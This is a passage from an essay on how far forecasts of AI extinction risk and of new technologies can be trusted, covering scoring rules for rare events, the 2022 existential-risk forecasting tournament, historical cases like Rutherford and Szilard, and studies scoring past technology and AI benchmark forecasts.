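*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views through debate over four months, although the organisers paid people for persuasive arguments. Besides expertise, the groups differed in their ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about extinction from AI. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruist meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to figures in the discussion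 of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

The wording of a question can matter more than who answers it. The institute asked 912 college graduates for the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 as a percentage, and their median answer was 2%. In a follow-up survey, it gave people examples of rare events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". According to titotal, the median answer was then 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. The effect is probably smaller for superforecasters, who have more practice with small probabilities than the public, and for AI experts, who have more settled opinions, but nobody in the tournament tested this.

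The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so they used reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters earned more for correctly predicting other forecasters' answers. Those who did this best also gave lower risks. Among the top fifth, the median probability of extinction by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for experts, although that second group had only five people. Hadshar warns that superforecasters may have scored well because they belong to a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with one another. Reciprocal scoring cannot correct an error that everyone shares, and a crowd whose members copy one another, as Keynes described, would score very well even if its forecasts were wrong.

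The answers are so far apart that many of the forecasters must be badly wrong, but some could still be right. A listener would normally check their track records to find out which.

### What a good record is worth on rare events

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who has called many elections correctly and then announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. They argue that nobody would or should believe this, because skill at predicting elections gives no reason to expect skill at predicting alien landings. They think human extinction caused by AI is just as unlike anything forecasters have been scored on.

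They add a separate argument that would apply even if the questions were similar. If one forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 1% and another at one in a million, the first may have the better overall record and still overestimate rare dangers by a factor of 10,000. This kind of mistake barely affects ordinary scores. The Shuttle's managers and engineers, for example, had almost the same Brier scores.

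Their thought experiment has two forecasters, F and G, who answer separate sets of questions. The true probabilities in each set are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both forecasters know every true probability, and F always reports it. G does too, except that G reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million. F is the better forecaster, and the question is how many forecasts a judge would need for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better score.

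The judge could use the Brier score or the logarithmic score, which penalises a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. Someone who gives 1% to an event pays about 0.01 if it doesn't happen and 4.6 if it does. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. G differs from F in method only on events with a true probability below 1%, which make up 1% of the questions.
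2. On such an event with true probability *p*, G's expected Brier score is worse by (0.01 − *p*)². This averages about 0.00003. Under the logarithmic score, the average difference is about 0.0025.
3. Averaged over all the questions, the gap is a hundred times smaller. It is about 0.0000003 under the Brier score and 0.000025 under the logarithmic score.
4. Luck moves individual scores far more than this. Under the Brier score, for example, a 70% forecast gets either 0.09 or 0.49.
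5. Luck averages out only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so detecting a gap ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many.

Rounding to powers of ten, Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that detecting a forecaster's habit of exaggerating rare risks would take about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and about a trillion under the Brier score. A fuller calculation gives roughly two billion and two trillion. No forecaster will ever answer that many questions, and Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the habit is "empirically undetectable".

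That conclusion is too strong. The numbers are so large mainly because F and G answer different questions, so the judge needs most of the questions to average out the luck of which events each of them got. If they answered the same questions, their scores would be identical on 99% of them and that luck would cancel. About 100,000 questions would then be enough under either score. Around 1,000 of these would have true probabilities below 1%, and about five of those 1,000 events would happen, whereas G's forecasts imply ten.

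A judge who asked only about rare events would need even fewer questions. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to events whose true chance is one in a million. If the judge asks about 300 independent events and none happens, the judge can be fairly sure that the forecasts are too high, because 300 events with a real 1% chance would all fail to happen only about 5% of the time. If the forecaster said 1 in 10,000 instead, the judge would need about 30,000 questions.

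The thought experiment does show that a good score on ordinary questions is almost no evidence of accuracy on rare ones. A superforecaster's record on elections and treaties gives little reason to prefer 0.38% to 3%, or to 0.001%. Testing people on hundreds of rare events would give better evidence, but the test could use only kinds of events that happen often enough somewhere to be counted, such as large earthquakes or the sudden death of a head of government. Someone would still have to judge whether skill at predicting these carries over to AI. The alien example is the stronger of Narayanan and Kapoor's two arguments.

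They do not apply this reasoning consistently. They write that anyone who gives the tournament's figures any weight should prefer the superforecasters' figures to the AI experts', because earlier research found that trained forecasters do better than specialists. That research concerned other kinds of questions, so by their own reasoning it should not settle which group's figures to prefer.

They also suspect that scoring rules push estimates up. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so a forecaster with a wide range in mind has reason to report a figure near the top of it. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 2% or 0.0002% scores best on average by reporting about 1%. But 1% is also that person's overall probability for the event, so the scoring rule doesn't distort the estimate. Ord and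 colleagues' formula for flawed arguments averages over possibilities in the same way.

### Acting without a trusted number

People who defend these forecasts have four main replies. Three are about whether a probability is useful, and would hold even if nobody could tell a good forecaster of extinction from a bad one. Only the reply about near-term events deals with measuring forecasters' skill.

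The most basic reply is that decisions imply probabilities whether or not anyone states them. Suppose, hypothetically, that a measure costs £1 billion and would halve the chance of a disaster costing £1 trillion. The measure is worth its price if the chance of disaster is above 0.2%, and a government that turns it down is acting as though the chance is lower. Knight himself conceded that in a single, isolated case, whether people can measure the uncertainty makes no difference to how they act. Rough estimates can be enough, since the government only has to know whether the risk is above or below 0.2%. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates are all above 0.2%, as is the superforecasters' median, though at least a quarter of superforecasters gave lower estimates.

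Narayanan and Kapoor would rather have governments choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, so that nobody needs to estimate the probability. This is sensible where such policies exist, but governments must also decide on measures that are worthwhile only if the danger is substantial. Narayanan and Kapoor reject one of these, restricting AI development, because they think it would probably increase the risk. A reader commenting on their essay asked how they could be confident of that if forecasts in this area are so unreliable. Narayanan and Kapoor have a better point about the arithmetic. If someone counts extinction as an almost unlimited loss, because it would prevent all future lives, then even a minuscule probability justifies any measure to prevent it, and errors in the probability no longer affect the decision.

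Defenders also say that people can see disagreements in numbers that they would miss in words. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she called herself an optimist about technology because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor use this story to show how differently people interpret the same figure, and say that 15% is about a thousand times higher than what they would call optimistic. They could see how much they disagreed with Khan only because she had given a number. Numbers also helped the tournament's organisers investigate the dispute. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about AI, and traced much of the disagreement to broader differences in how they see the world.

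But a probability can hide how little the forecaster knows. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that inside an AI laboratory, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Outsiders interpret the 10% as they would a 10% risk from a plane or a drug, where somebody has counted failures. A forecaster can avoid some of this confusion by giving a range and the reasons for it.

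A further reply is that without a reference class or a theory, an estimate of 0.01% is no better founded than one of 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor list several reasons why forecasters may exaggerate the danger, for example that people who think AI is immensely powerful are more likely to work on it. They leave out the reasons why forecasters may understate it, because they think whoever wants to restrict people's freedom has to make the case. That is a defensible rule for politics, but it isn't evidence that the risk is small.

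Ignorance doesn't justify a high estimate either. titotal imagines asking a friend, Ed, for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. Ed knows little about volcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure of anything, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, or 0.007%. Estimates can also be too low. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him a 50% chance at each and arrived at 2%, which Silver later acknowledged was far too low. He probably erred by treating the stages as independent, when a candidate who survives one is more likely to survive the next. Someone who multiplies the probabilities of all the steps an AI would need to take to destroy humanity can easily make the same mistake.

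The reply that does address skill is that forecasters can be tested on events that would come before a catastrophe, such as AI systems reaching a certain ability or companies replacing workers with them. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a good record on such milestones is evidence about later ones, provided the questions are about something that matters. Their example is a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Forecasters there gave it 96%, which Narayanan and Kapoor thought was right, but only because the question defined intelligence by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

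In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they again decline to put probabilities on their expectations for AI, but they make predictions that could show whether those expectations are wrong. According to Austin ML Journal Club's summary of the essay, also titled *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they still hold that probabilities of AI risk lack a meaningful foundation. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, a joint statement with people who expect much faster progress, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) predict that AI will probably max out existing benchmarks by 2028, but will still fail at some routine real-world tasks through at least 2029.

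Such predictions can identify people who understand the pace of AI progress, but they may not settle the argument about extinction. According to the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, the participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators, so scoring those forecasts would do little to distinguish the two groups. After the tournament, the organisers also asked participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. Hadshar reports that under this assumption the median estimate of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among the AI experts. The experts' estimate was about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and six times with it. Most of their disagreement was therefore about what would happen after AGI arrives, and a record of predicting when it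 arrives can't show who is right about that.

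## How past forecasts of new technologies turned out

Nobody can yet score forecasts of what would follow AGI, but people have been predicting other new technologies for more than a century, and many of the dates they gave have passed. The results bear on all four views. If specialists should be trusted only within their experience, they should have predicted new technologies little better than other people. If knowledge of causes carries over to new situations, specialists should have done well wherever they understood the causes. If past cases are the best guide, simple trends should have been more accurate than specialists' opinions. On the fourth view, any success should be hard to distinguish from luck.

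Writers who warn against relying on experts' predictions often start with atomic energy and the aeroplane.

### Rutherford's moonshine

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the world's leading nuclear physicist, spoke about atomic energy at a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science. According to the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), he said experiments had proved that hopes of releasing it were moonshine. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) gives a more careful version, in which he dismissed only the idea of using atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge", which is hardly a forecast. But Rutherford's biographer A. S. Eve quotes him as adding, at the same meeting, that people were unlikely ever to control atomic energy on a commercially useful scale, a forecast that turned out to be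 wrong.

Rutherford had a good reason for his forecast. His colleagues had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 MeV, but by his later estimate only about one proton in 100 million caused a split. If each proton carried 1 MeV, the experimenters were putting in about six million times as much energy as they got out. He was wrong to generalise from this method to every possible method.

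Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany that spring, read about the speech in the newspapers. In *Reminiscences* (1968), he recalls thinking of a way round the problem as he crossed a London street. Neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel them. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each split could cause two more without a continuing supply of outside energy. After 80 doublings, a single round would split about as many atoms as there are in half a kilogram of uranium.

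Szilard is now famous for foreseeing the chain reaction, but he did not know which element would produce one. He first suspected beryllium, partly because physicists were using a wrong figure for the mass of helium, and later indium. He patented the idea in 1934 and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. On 21 December 1938, having failed to make the process work, he gave up and wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. That same month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium struck by neutrons produced barium, a much lighter element. The uranium nuclei were splitting in two, and uranium was the element Szilard needed. When he heard about the discovery in January, he cabled London to cancel his letter.

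Other specialists had disagreed about atomic energy for decades. Badash and colleagues report that Albert Einstein and Niels Bohr doubted in the mid-1930s that anyone would harness it, while the Nobel Prize-winning chemists Frederick Soddy, Francis Aston and Frédéric Joliot-Curie expected someone to. A layperson who wanted to defer to experts could have found eminent ones on either side.

Physicists' opinions changed quickly once they knew about fission. When J. Robert Oppenheimer heard the news from a colleague at Berkeley, he gave a theoretical proof that it was impossible. A few hours later he saw the evidence on an oscilloscope, and within minutes he suggested that fission should release neutrons. He was soon talking about power plants and bombs. The physicists had lacked one fact about uranium, and once they had it, their general knowledge of nuclei became much more useful. They still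 misjudged the timing. Badash and colleagues find that nuclear physicists in 1939 thought a weapon was a matter for the next generation.

### Fermi's remote possibility

Soon after Szilard learned of fission, he asked the physicist Isidor Rabi to tell Enrico Fermi that any work on a chain reaction should stay secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to ask him why, Fermi said there was only a remote possibility that fission released neutrons and so allowed a chain reaction. Rabi asked what he meant by "remote possibility", and Fermi said 10%. Rabi objected that 10% is not remote if people may die of it.

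On 3 March 1939 Szilard and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons, and an experiment by Fermi soon confirmed the result. In December 1942 Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* retells the conversation as part of an argument about AI, and moves from Szilard's idea in 1933 to Fermi's reply within a few lines.

Fermi's estimate of 10% holds up better than his wording. Events with a 10% chance sometimes happen, so this one cannot show whether he was well calibrated. According to Szilard's account, given many years later, Fermi thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it was to assume that one would work and take precautions.

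### Wilbur Wright's fifty years

In a speech in Paris in 1908, Wilbur Wright confessed that he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for 50 years. The brothers made their first powered flights in December 1903.

There are at least three versions of what Wilbur Wright said. *Not within a Thousand Years* quotes an account in which he wrote that people would fly some day, but not within the brothers' lifetime. Orville later remembered him saying it would not happen within a thousand years. All three were wrong, but the differences make it hard to treat any of them as a considered estimate.

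Wilbur made the remark after a bad summer of testing in North Carolina. The brothers' new glider had broken the distance record with a flight of 389 feet, but its wings produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. They suspected the published figures they had used were wrong. Wilbur had as much relevant experience as almost anyone alive, but he was judging the whole problem by a setback that he and Orville overcame within about a year.

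### What the famous errors can prove

Toby Ord uses these cases in his book *The Precipice* (2020). He argues that when eminent scientists dismiss a technology, people should take their doubts seriously but not bet their lives on them. Yudkowsky uses the same cases in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) to support a stronger claim. He expects that no clear sign will persuade everyone that AGI is close before somebody builds it. Fermi knew three months before his reactor started that it was coming, but people outside the project could still have thought it was fifty years away.

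*Failures in technology forecasting?* argues that the cases are weaker than they look. Rutherford's remark helped to provoke Szilard's idea, which refuted it, so the short gap between the two was not simply bad luck. Rutherford may even have been hiding what he saw as a possible weapon. Badash and colleagues lend this a little support, reporting that in about 1930 he told a senior defence official that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country's defence. Fermi's 10% may have been a reasonable estimate, and Wilbur Wright may have been venting his frustration in private. The builders of the atomic bomb also worked in wartime secrecy, which partly explains why outsiders were surprised.

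Even if all these cases were clear errors, they would not show how often experts are wrong. Suppose specialists have confidently dismissed 1,000 technologies. There would be 10 errors to find if they were wrong 1% of the time, and 990 if they were wrong 99% of the time. Someone looking for four good examples would probably find them either way.

Readers of the essay replied that Rutherford could hardly have expected his dismissal to inspire the discovery, so the story makes technology look even less predictable. They added that a listener who hears "remote possibility" and never asks for a number is misled even if the speaker privately means 10%. Fermi had also thought a chain reaction was probably impossible four years before he produced one, so he evidently lacked the information to forecast it.

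Daniel Kokotajlo, another reader, gave the best answer to the objection that the examples were cherry-picked. If only about 100 technologies have been as important as the aeroplane and the atomic bomb, then those two alone mean that at least 2% of such technologies took nearly everyone by surprise. That minimum is useful to anyone preparing for a dangerous technology, though it depends on who draws up the list of 100 and on how surprised people really were.

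Ord's conclusion holds despite the criticism, because it requires only that confident dismissals sometimes fail. Yudkowsky's prediction about AGI needs more support, since it depends on how developers and outsiders will behave in a particular case. Researchers have to score whole collections of forecasts, including the dull ones, to find out how often specialists are wrong.

### Scoring whole collections

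Several researchers have checked how past technology forecasts turned out. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, checked predictions Americans made in that period. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, used a list of 100 innovations the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely by the year 2000. Fye and colleagues (2013) scored about 300 technology forecasts for the US Department of Defense. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, looked at predictions from the 1990s about warfare in 2020.

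| Study | Forecasts | What counted as right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | Predictions by Americans, 1890–1940 | Fulfilled, or on the way to being fulfilled | Under 50% |
| Albright | 100 innovations, forecast in 1967 for 2000 | Eight judges on average rated it a good prediction that had come true | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 technology forecasts | The event happened close to the predicted date | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond that |
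| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies, forecast in the 1990s for 2020 | Judges scored each from 0 to 1 for whether it existed by the deadline | 76% on average |

The gap between 14% and 76% comes partly from different scoring rules. Fye and colleagues required the event to happen within 30% of the forecast's time span on either side of the predicted date. A 1995 forecast of a device for 2020 looks 25 years ahead, so the device could appear up to 7.5 years early or late. If it appeared in 2005, 15 years early, the forecast would fail their test, but Kott and Perconti would count it as correct because the device existed by 2020.

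Their test was generous in other ways too. A technology counted if anyone in the world had built and tested a working system, sold it or used it experimentally. The ten judges were senior scientists working for the US Army, and Kott and Perconti settled disagreements by choosing the prevailing view, giving extra weight to the most knowledgeable judges. One forecaster predicted that there would be no laser weapons on aircraft by 2020, while two others predicted a laser that could shoot down aircraft, so these predictions were unlikely to all be entirely wrong. On the other hand, the researchers removed the forecasters' caveats, which turned some careful statements into flat predictions.

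Kott and Perconti also left out technologies that arrived without anyone on the list predicting them. They acknowledge that this is a serious gap, since an army can suffer as much from a weapon it failed to foresee as from one that it expected but that never arrived. The 76% therefore measures how often the predicted technologies appeared, not how much of the technology of 2020 the forecasters predicted.

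Kahn and Wiener look much worse when we consider how confident they were. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the claims that these innovations were very likely by 2000. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, Muehlhauser (2016) considers whether this means they expected 90–95% of the innovations to happen. He points to their second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds of five to one imply a probability of 83%, so they must have thought the items on the first list were likelier than that. Only about 45 of the 100 innovations on the first list came true. Muehlhauser warns that many of the forecasts were vague, and that nobody asked other experts in 1967 about the same list, so we can't tell whether Kahn and Wiener did better or worse than their contemporaries.

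About 80% of the 1967 forecasts about computers and communication came true, compared with less than half in every other field. The judges gave high marks to the forecasts of widespread business computers and direct satellite broadcasts, and low marks to those of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. Albright's explanation is that computers were already becoming steadily cheaper and more capable, so forecasters could extend a trend that continued. Kott and Perconti found a similar pattern 30 years later, with an average accuracy of 87% for sensing, communication and other information technologies, and 65% for weapons, vehicles and armour.

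The largest of these studies, Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), also found that forecasts based on trends were more accurate than those based on expert opinion, though both beat uninformed guesses. It covered predictions at least ten years ahead about technology, energy, population, the economy and the environment. Her team found 761 forecasts in 16 documents that were specific enough to check, and could establish what had happened for 435 of them. They used the same 30% rule as Fye and colleagues. Forecasts more than 20 years ahead did no worse than those for ten years, which conflicts with the earlier finding for technology alone. The 30% rule allows larger errors over longer time spans, so a 30-year forecast can be nine years out and still pass. Some forecasts were also easy, such as that most of the world's people would still live in Asia in 2000.

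In Wise's study, the most direct test of specialists, accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical expertise and unrelated to expertise in the particular subject. This is what we would expect on the first view. But the study covers only published predictions, and a specialist who thought a question unanswerable may have published nothing. It also predates modern methods of eliciting probabilities.

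### Two verdicts on futurists

In 2022 two writers looked at the records of well-known futurists and reached different conclusions. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had commissioned a review of predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Asimov was right about half the time, while Heinlein did badly. Karnofsky concluded in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that past failures are no reason to dismiss long-range forecasting.

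The software engineer Dan Luu, in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, examined a different group, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and found that most of them were rarely right. Luu scored vague predictions more strictly and thought the review behind Karnofsky's verdict had been too lenient. Luu also wanted to know which ways of predicting work, while Karnofsky wanted to know whether the record was bad enough to make such forecasts worthless. A success rate of one half on bold predictions can be enough to show that they are not worthless.

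Luu found that the worst forecasters applied one or two big ideas, such as exponential progress, to subjects they knew little about. Those who forecast well had detailed knowledge of the industry they wrote about, such as Microsoft executives discussing software. This is some evidence for trusting specialists, and it conflicts with Wise's result. But Luu found few successful forecasters, and they mostly predicted the near future of an existing industry, where their experience still applied.

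### Costs that fall with experience

Energy technology allows a closer comparison between specialists and trends, because a cost is a number that both can predict. Many products become cheaper by a roughly constant percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. This relationship is called an experience curve, or Wright's law, after Theodore Wright, an aeronautical engineer who described it for aeroplanes in 1936. If the cost is *C*₀ when producers have made *x*₀ units, then the cost after *x* units is

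*C* = *C*₀ (*x*/*x*₀)⁻ᵇ

and each doubling reduces the cost by a share of 1 − 2⁻ᵇ.

Suppose a solar panel costs $100 when manufacturers have made 1,000 of them, and each doubling of total production cuts the cost by 20%. The panel will cost $80 after 2,000 units, $64 after 4,000 and about $51 after 8,000. After ten doublings, or about a million units, it will cost about $11. If each doubling actually cuts the cost by 15%, it will cost about $20 at that point.

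The curve alone doesn't show when the cost will fall to a given level. If total output to date doubles every two years, a panel will cost $11 in 20 years, and if it doubles every three years, that will take 30. A forecaster must therefore also predict how fast production will grow, which depends on subsidies and demand as well as engineering. Another simple model avoids this step by assuming the cost falls by a fixed percentage every year.

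*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (Meng et al., 2021) tested both kinds of model against experts. It compared forecasts for 2019 with the actual costs of six technologies, using estimates that energy experts had given in earlier years and models fitted to the cost data available at the time. The models did better than the experts, but experts and models both underestimated progress in almost every case, probably because government policies and growing markets had changed the whole sector.

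This result gives the third view only limited support, because the models had years of cost data and the forecasters were extending a series rather than predicting something unprecedented. No such data existed for chain reactions in 1938, so nobody could have fitted an experience curve to them. The models also missed in the same direction as the experts, so averaging their forecasts would not have corrected the error.

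### Early predictions of human-level AI

AI specialists have their own history of confident predictions. In 1965 Herbert Simon, who helped found the field and later developed the account of intuition as recognition, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when AI would reach human level, the earliest from 1950. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts and non-experts made similar predictions, and recent predictions resembled older ones that had already failed.

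If forecasters say "about twenty years" in every decade, their forecasts are little evidence that AI is twenty years away or that it is further off. These findings therefore don't justify dismissing predictions of advanced AI, though people have often used them that way. The usual prediction of 15 to 25 years, if made in 2011, points to a date between 2026 and 2036, so its deadline is only now arriving. People who repeat the same answer for long enough may also eventually be right. The specialists in Armstrong and Sotala's collection had no tested theory of what human-level AI would require, and most had no measured trend that led to it.

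### Timing, feasibility and the direction of error

The famous quotations make specialists look too pessimistic, and Kahn and Wiener's list makes forecasters look too optimistic, largely because each collection contains forecasts that can miss in only one direction. A prediction that a technology is impossible can err only by being too pessimistic, and the reverse is true of a prediction that a technology will exist. To detect a bias, researchers need forecasts that can miss in either direction, such as forecasts of dates and costs.

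Past forecasts of new technologies show no bias that holds across all fields. Mullins found that events were equally likely to happen earlier or later than predicted. Energy experts overestimated future costs, while Simon and many other early AI researchers expected advances too soon. Wise found that predictions of change and predictions of no change were equally accurate. A listener therefore cannot correct a specialist's forecast by always moving the date in the same direction, although a known bias in one field, such as the overestimation of energy costs, is worth taking into account.

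Forecasters seem better at identifying what people will work on than at saying when it will succeed. Kott and Perconti judged that 89% of the 81 forecasts they assessed pointed to promising research that was still active, which was higher than their average score for technologies that actually existed. Fye and colleagues applied a stricter test of dates, and six out of seven long-range forecasts failed it. Wise found that predictions of a technology's effects on society were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technology itself.

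When a specialist calls a technology impossible, an outsider can ask whether the reasons apply to every way of building it or only to the ways people have tried. Rutherford had correctly shown that one way of releasing atomic energy wasted almost all the energy put into it, but he had no argument against a process that nobody had discovered. The physicists who later ruled out igniting the atmosphere had a stronger kind of argument, because they set a limit on any reaction of the type they feared.

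## How specialists, superforecasters and trend lines have done on AI

Most studies of past technology forecasts scored what people had chosen to publish, so specialists and generalists seldom answered the same questions. The 2022 tournament on long-run risks, which produced the extinction forecasts discussed earlier, allows a fairer comparison. Its organisers also asked the 169 participants about the next few years in AI, energy and weapons, and by mid-2025 they could score 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the specialists' answers with the superforecasters'.

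### The tournament's AI questions

Four of the questions were about how well AI would do on tests. Three of the tests were benchmarks, standard sets of problems that researchers use to compare AI systems: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

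| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups gave each of these results a probability below 50%, but the specialists' estimates were more than twice as high as the superforecasters'.

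A listener can use these figures to decide whom to trust next time. The specialists' probability for the Olympiad result, 8.6%, was about 3.7 times the superforecasters' 2.3%, so someone who had trusted the two groups' AI forecasts equally should have moved to odds of 3.7 to 1 in favour of the specialists' forecasts. Multiplying the ratios for all four questions gives odds of about 65 to 1, but that is far too strong because it treats the results as independent. All four depended on how quickly language models improved after 2022, and anyone who underestimated that would have done badly on every question, so the results are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

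In 2022 nobody had seen a machine win Olympiad gold, yet the specialists' forecasts were closer than those of the best generalists. This is some evidence against the view that trust should stop where experience stops. It is stronger evidence against the view that a generalist working from past cases will outdo a specialist on something new, since superforecasters typically work that way. But if a government had asked, both groups would have said that AI would probably not reach gold standard by 2025.

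### Energy forecasts and overall accuracy

The specialists may have done better on AI because they understood what was driving it, or just because they expected rapid progress in general. The energy questions suggest that general optimism was at least part of the reason, because the specialists again expected more progress than the superforecasters and this time were further from the truth. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the specialists. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the specialists 0.60 million.

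Two questions are too few to establish a general bias, but they do show that knowing how a technology works is not always enough to forecast its price. Engineers understand very well how to split water with electricity, but the price of the hydrogen also depends on demand and on the cost of power, equipment and loans. In the comparison of six energy technologies described in the previous section, experts had made the opposite mistake and expected costs to fall too slowly. Assuming that energy experts are always too pessimistic would therefore not have corrected the 2022 forecasts.

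Over all the scored questions, superforecasters and specialists answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could be due to chance. A sample of the educated public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile. Tetlock's political experts had shown no such lead over newspaper readers. The public's much lower score is some evidence that knowledge helps on new questions, though the participants had also spent months on the exercise, and the public presumably had not.

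Individual participants did not beat either of two very simple rules, predicting no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

This supports forecasting from the past, but the choice of questions favored the rules. Many questions were about rare events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. A careful forecaster who gives a 3% chance to a war that never breaks out gets a slightly worse score than someone who always predicts no change. But someone using the no-change rule would have predicted that MATH scores would stay at their 2022 level and that no AI would win Olympiad gold. A method can score well on average and still fail on the few questions where something new happens,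 which are the ones that matter to people preparing for an unprecedented event.

The organisers also checked whether the most accurate participants held any particular view of the long-run dangers. The correlations were all close to zero. This supports sceptics who say that accuracy on ordinary forecasts cannot show whose extinction estimate to believe. But scores based on 38 questions depend a good deal on luck, which could hide a modest correlation. Even a strong correlation would have shown only that accurate participants agree about extinction, and they could still all be wrong.

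The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The specialists gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

### Forecasting AI one year ahead

The tournament's participants made their forecasts, which looked up to three years ahead, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. People with newer data and shorter forecasting periods have done better. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey from the website AI Digest, predicting how AI would develop by the end of that year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the results with the survey's organisers.

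About 73% of respondents were specialists who had studied AI or worked in it, but four-fifths of these specialists had five years' experience or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score given in the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
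| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches human experts. OpenAI's o3 model soon made some of the starting scores out of date by raising the best results to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath.

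The median forecast was almost exact on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, somewhat too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on the other two, with the largest miss on Cybench. Some respondents who explained their Cybench forecasts had not extended the trend. They reasoned instead that the tasks were hard, or that AI companies would not want to advertise their models' hacking ability. These were sensible arguments about causes, but they led away from the right answer.

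Forecasting next year's score on an existing benchmark involves little novelty. The respondents had more trouble with AI's effects on the world, where they had less data. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the true figure was $30.4 billion. The starting figure in the survey, $4.7 billion, was partly out of date, and many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple. Someone who extended the trend by tripling the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion would still have forecast only $19.2 billion, more than a third too low, because revenue grew 4.8-fold.

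They overestimated public concern, though. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. They thought OpenAI would probably raise its risk ratings for its own models in cybersecurity and autonomy, which it did. But they gave only a 30% chance of a rise for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, which also happened.

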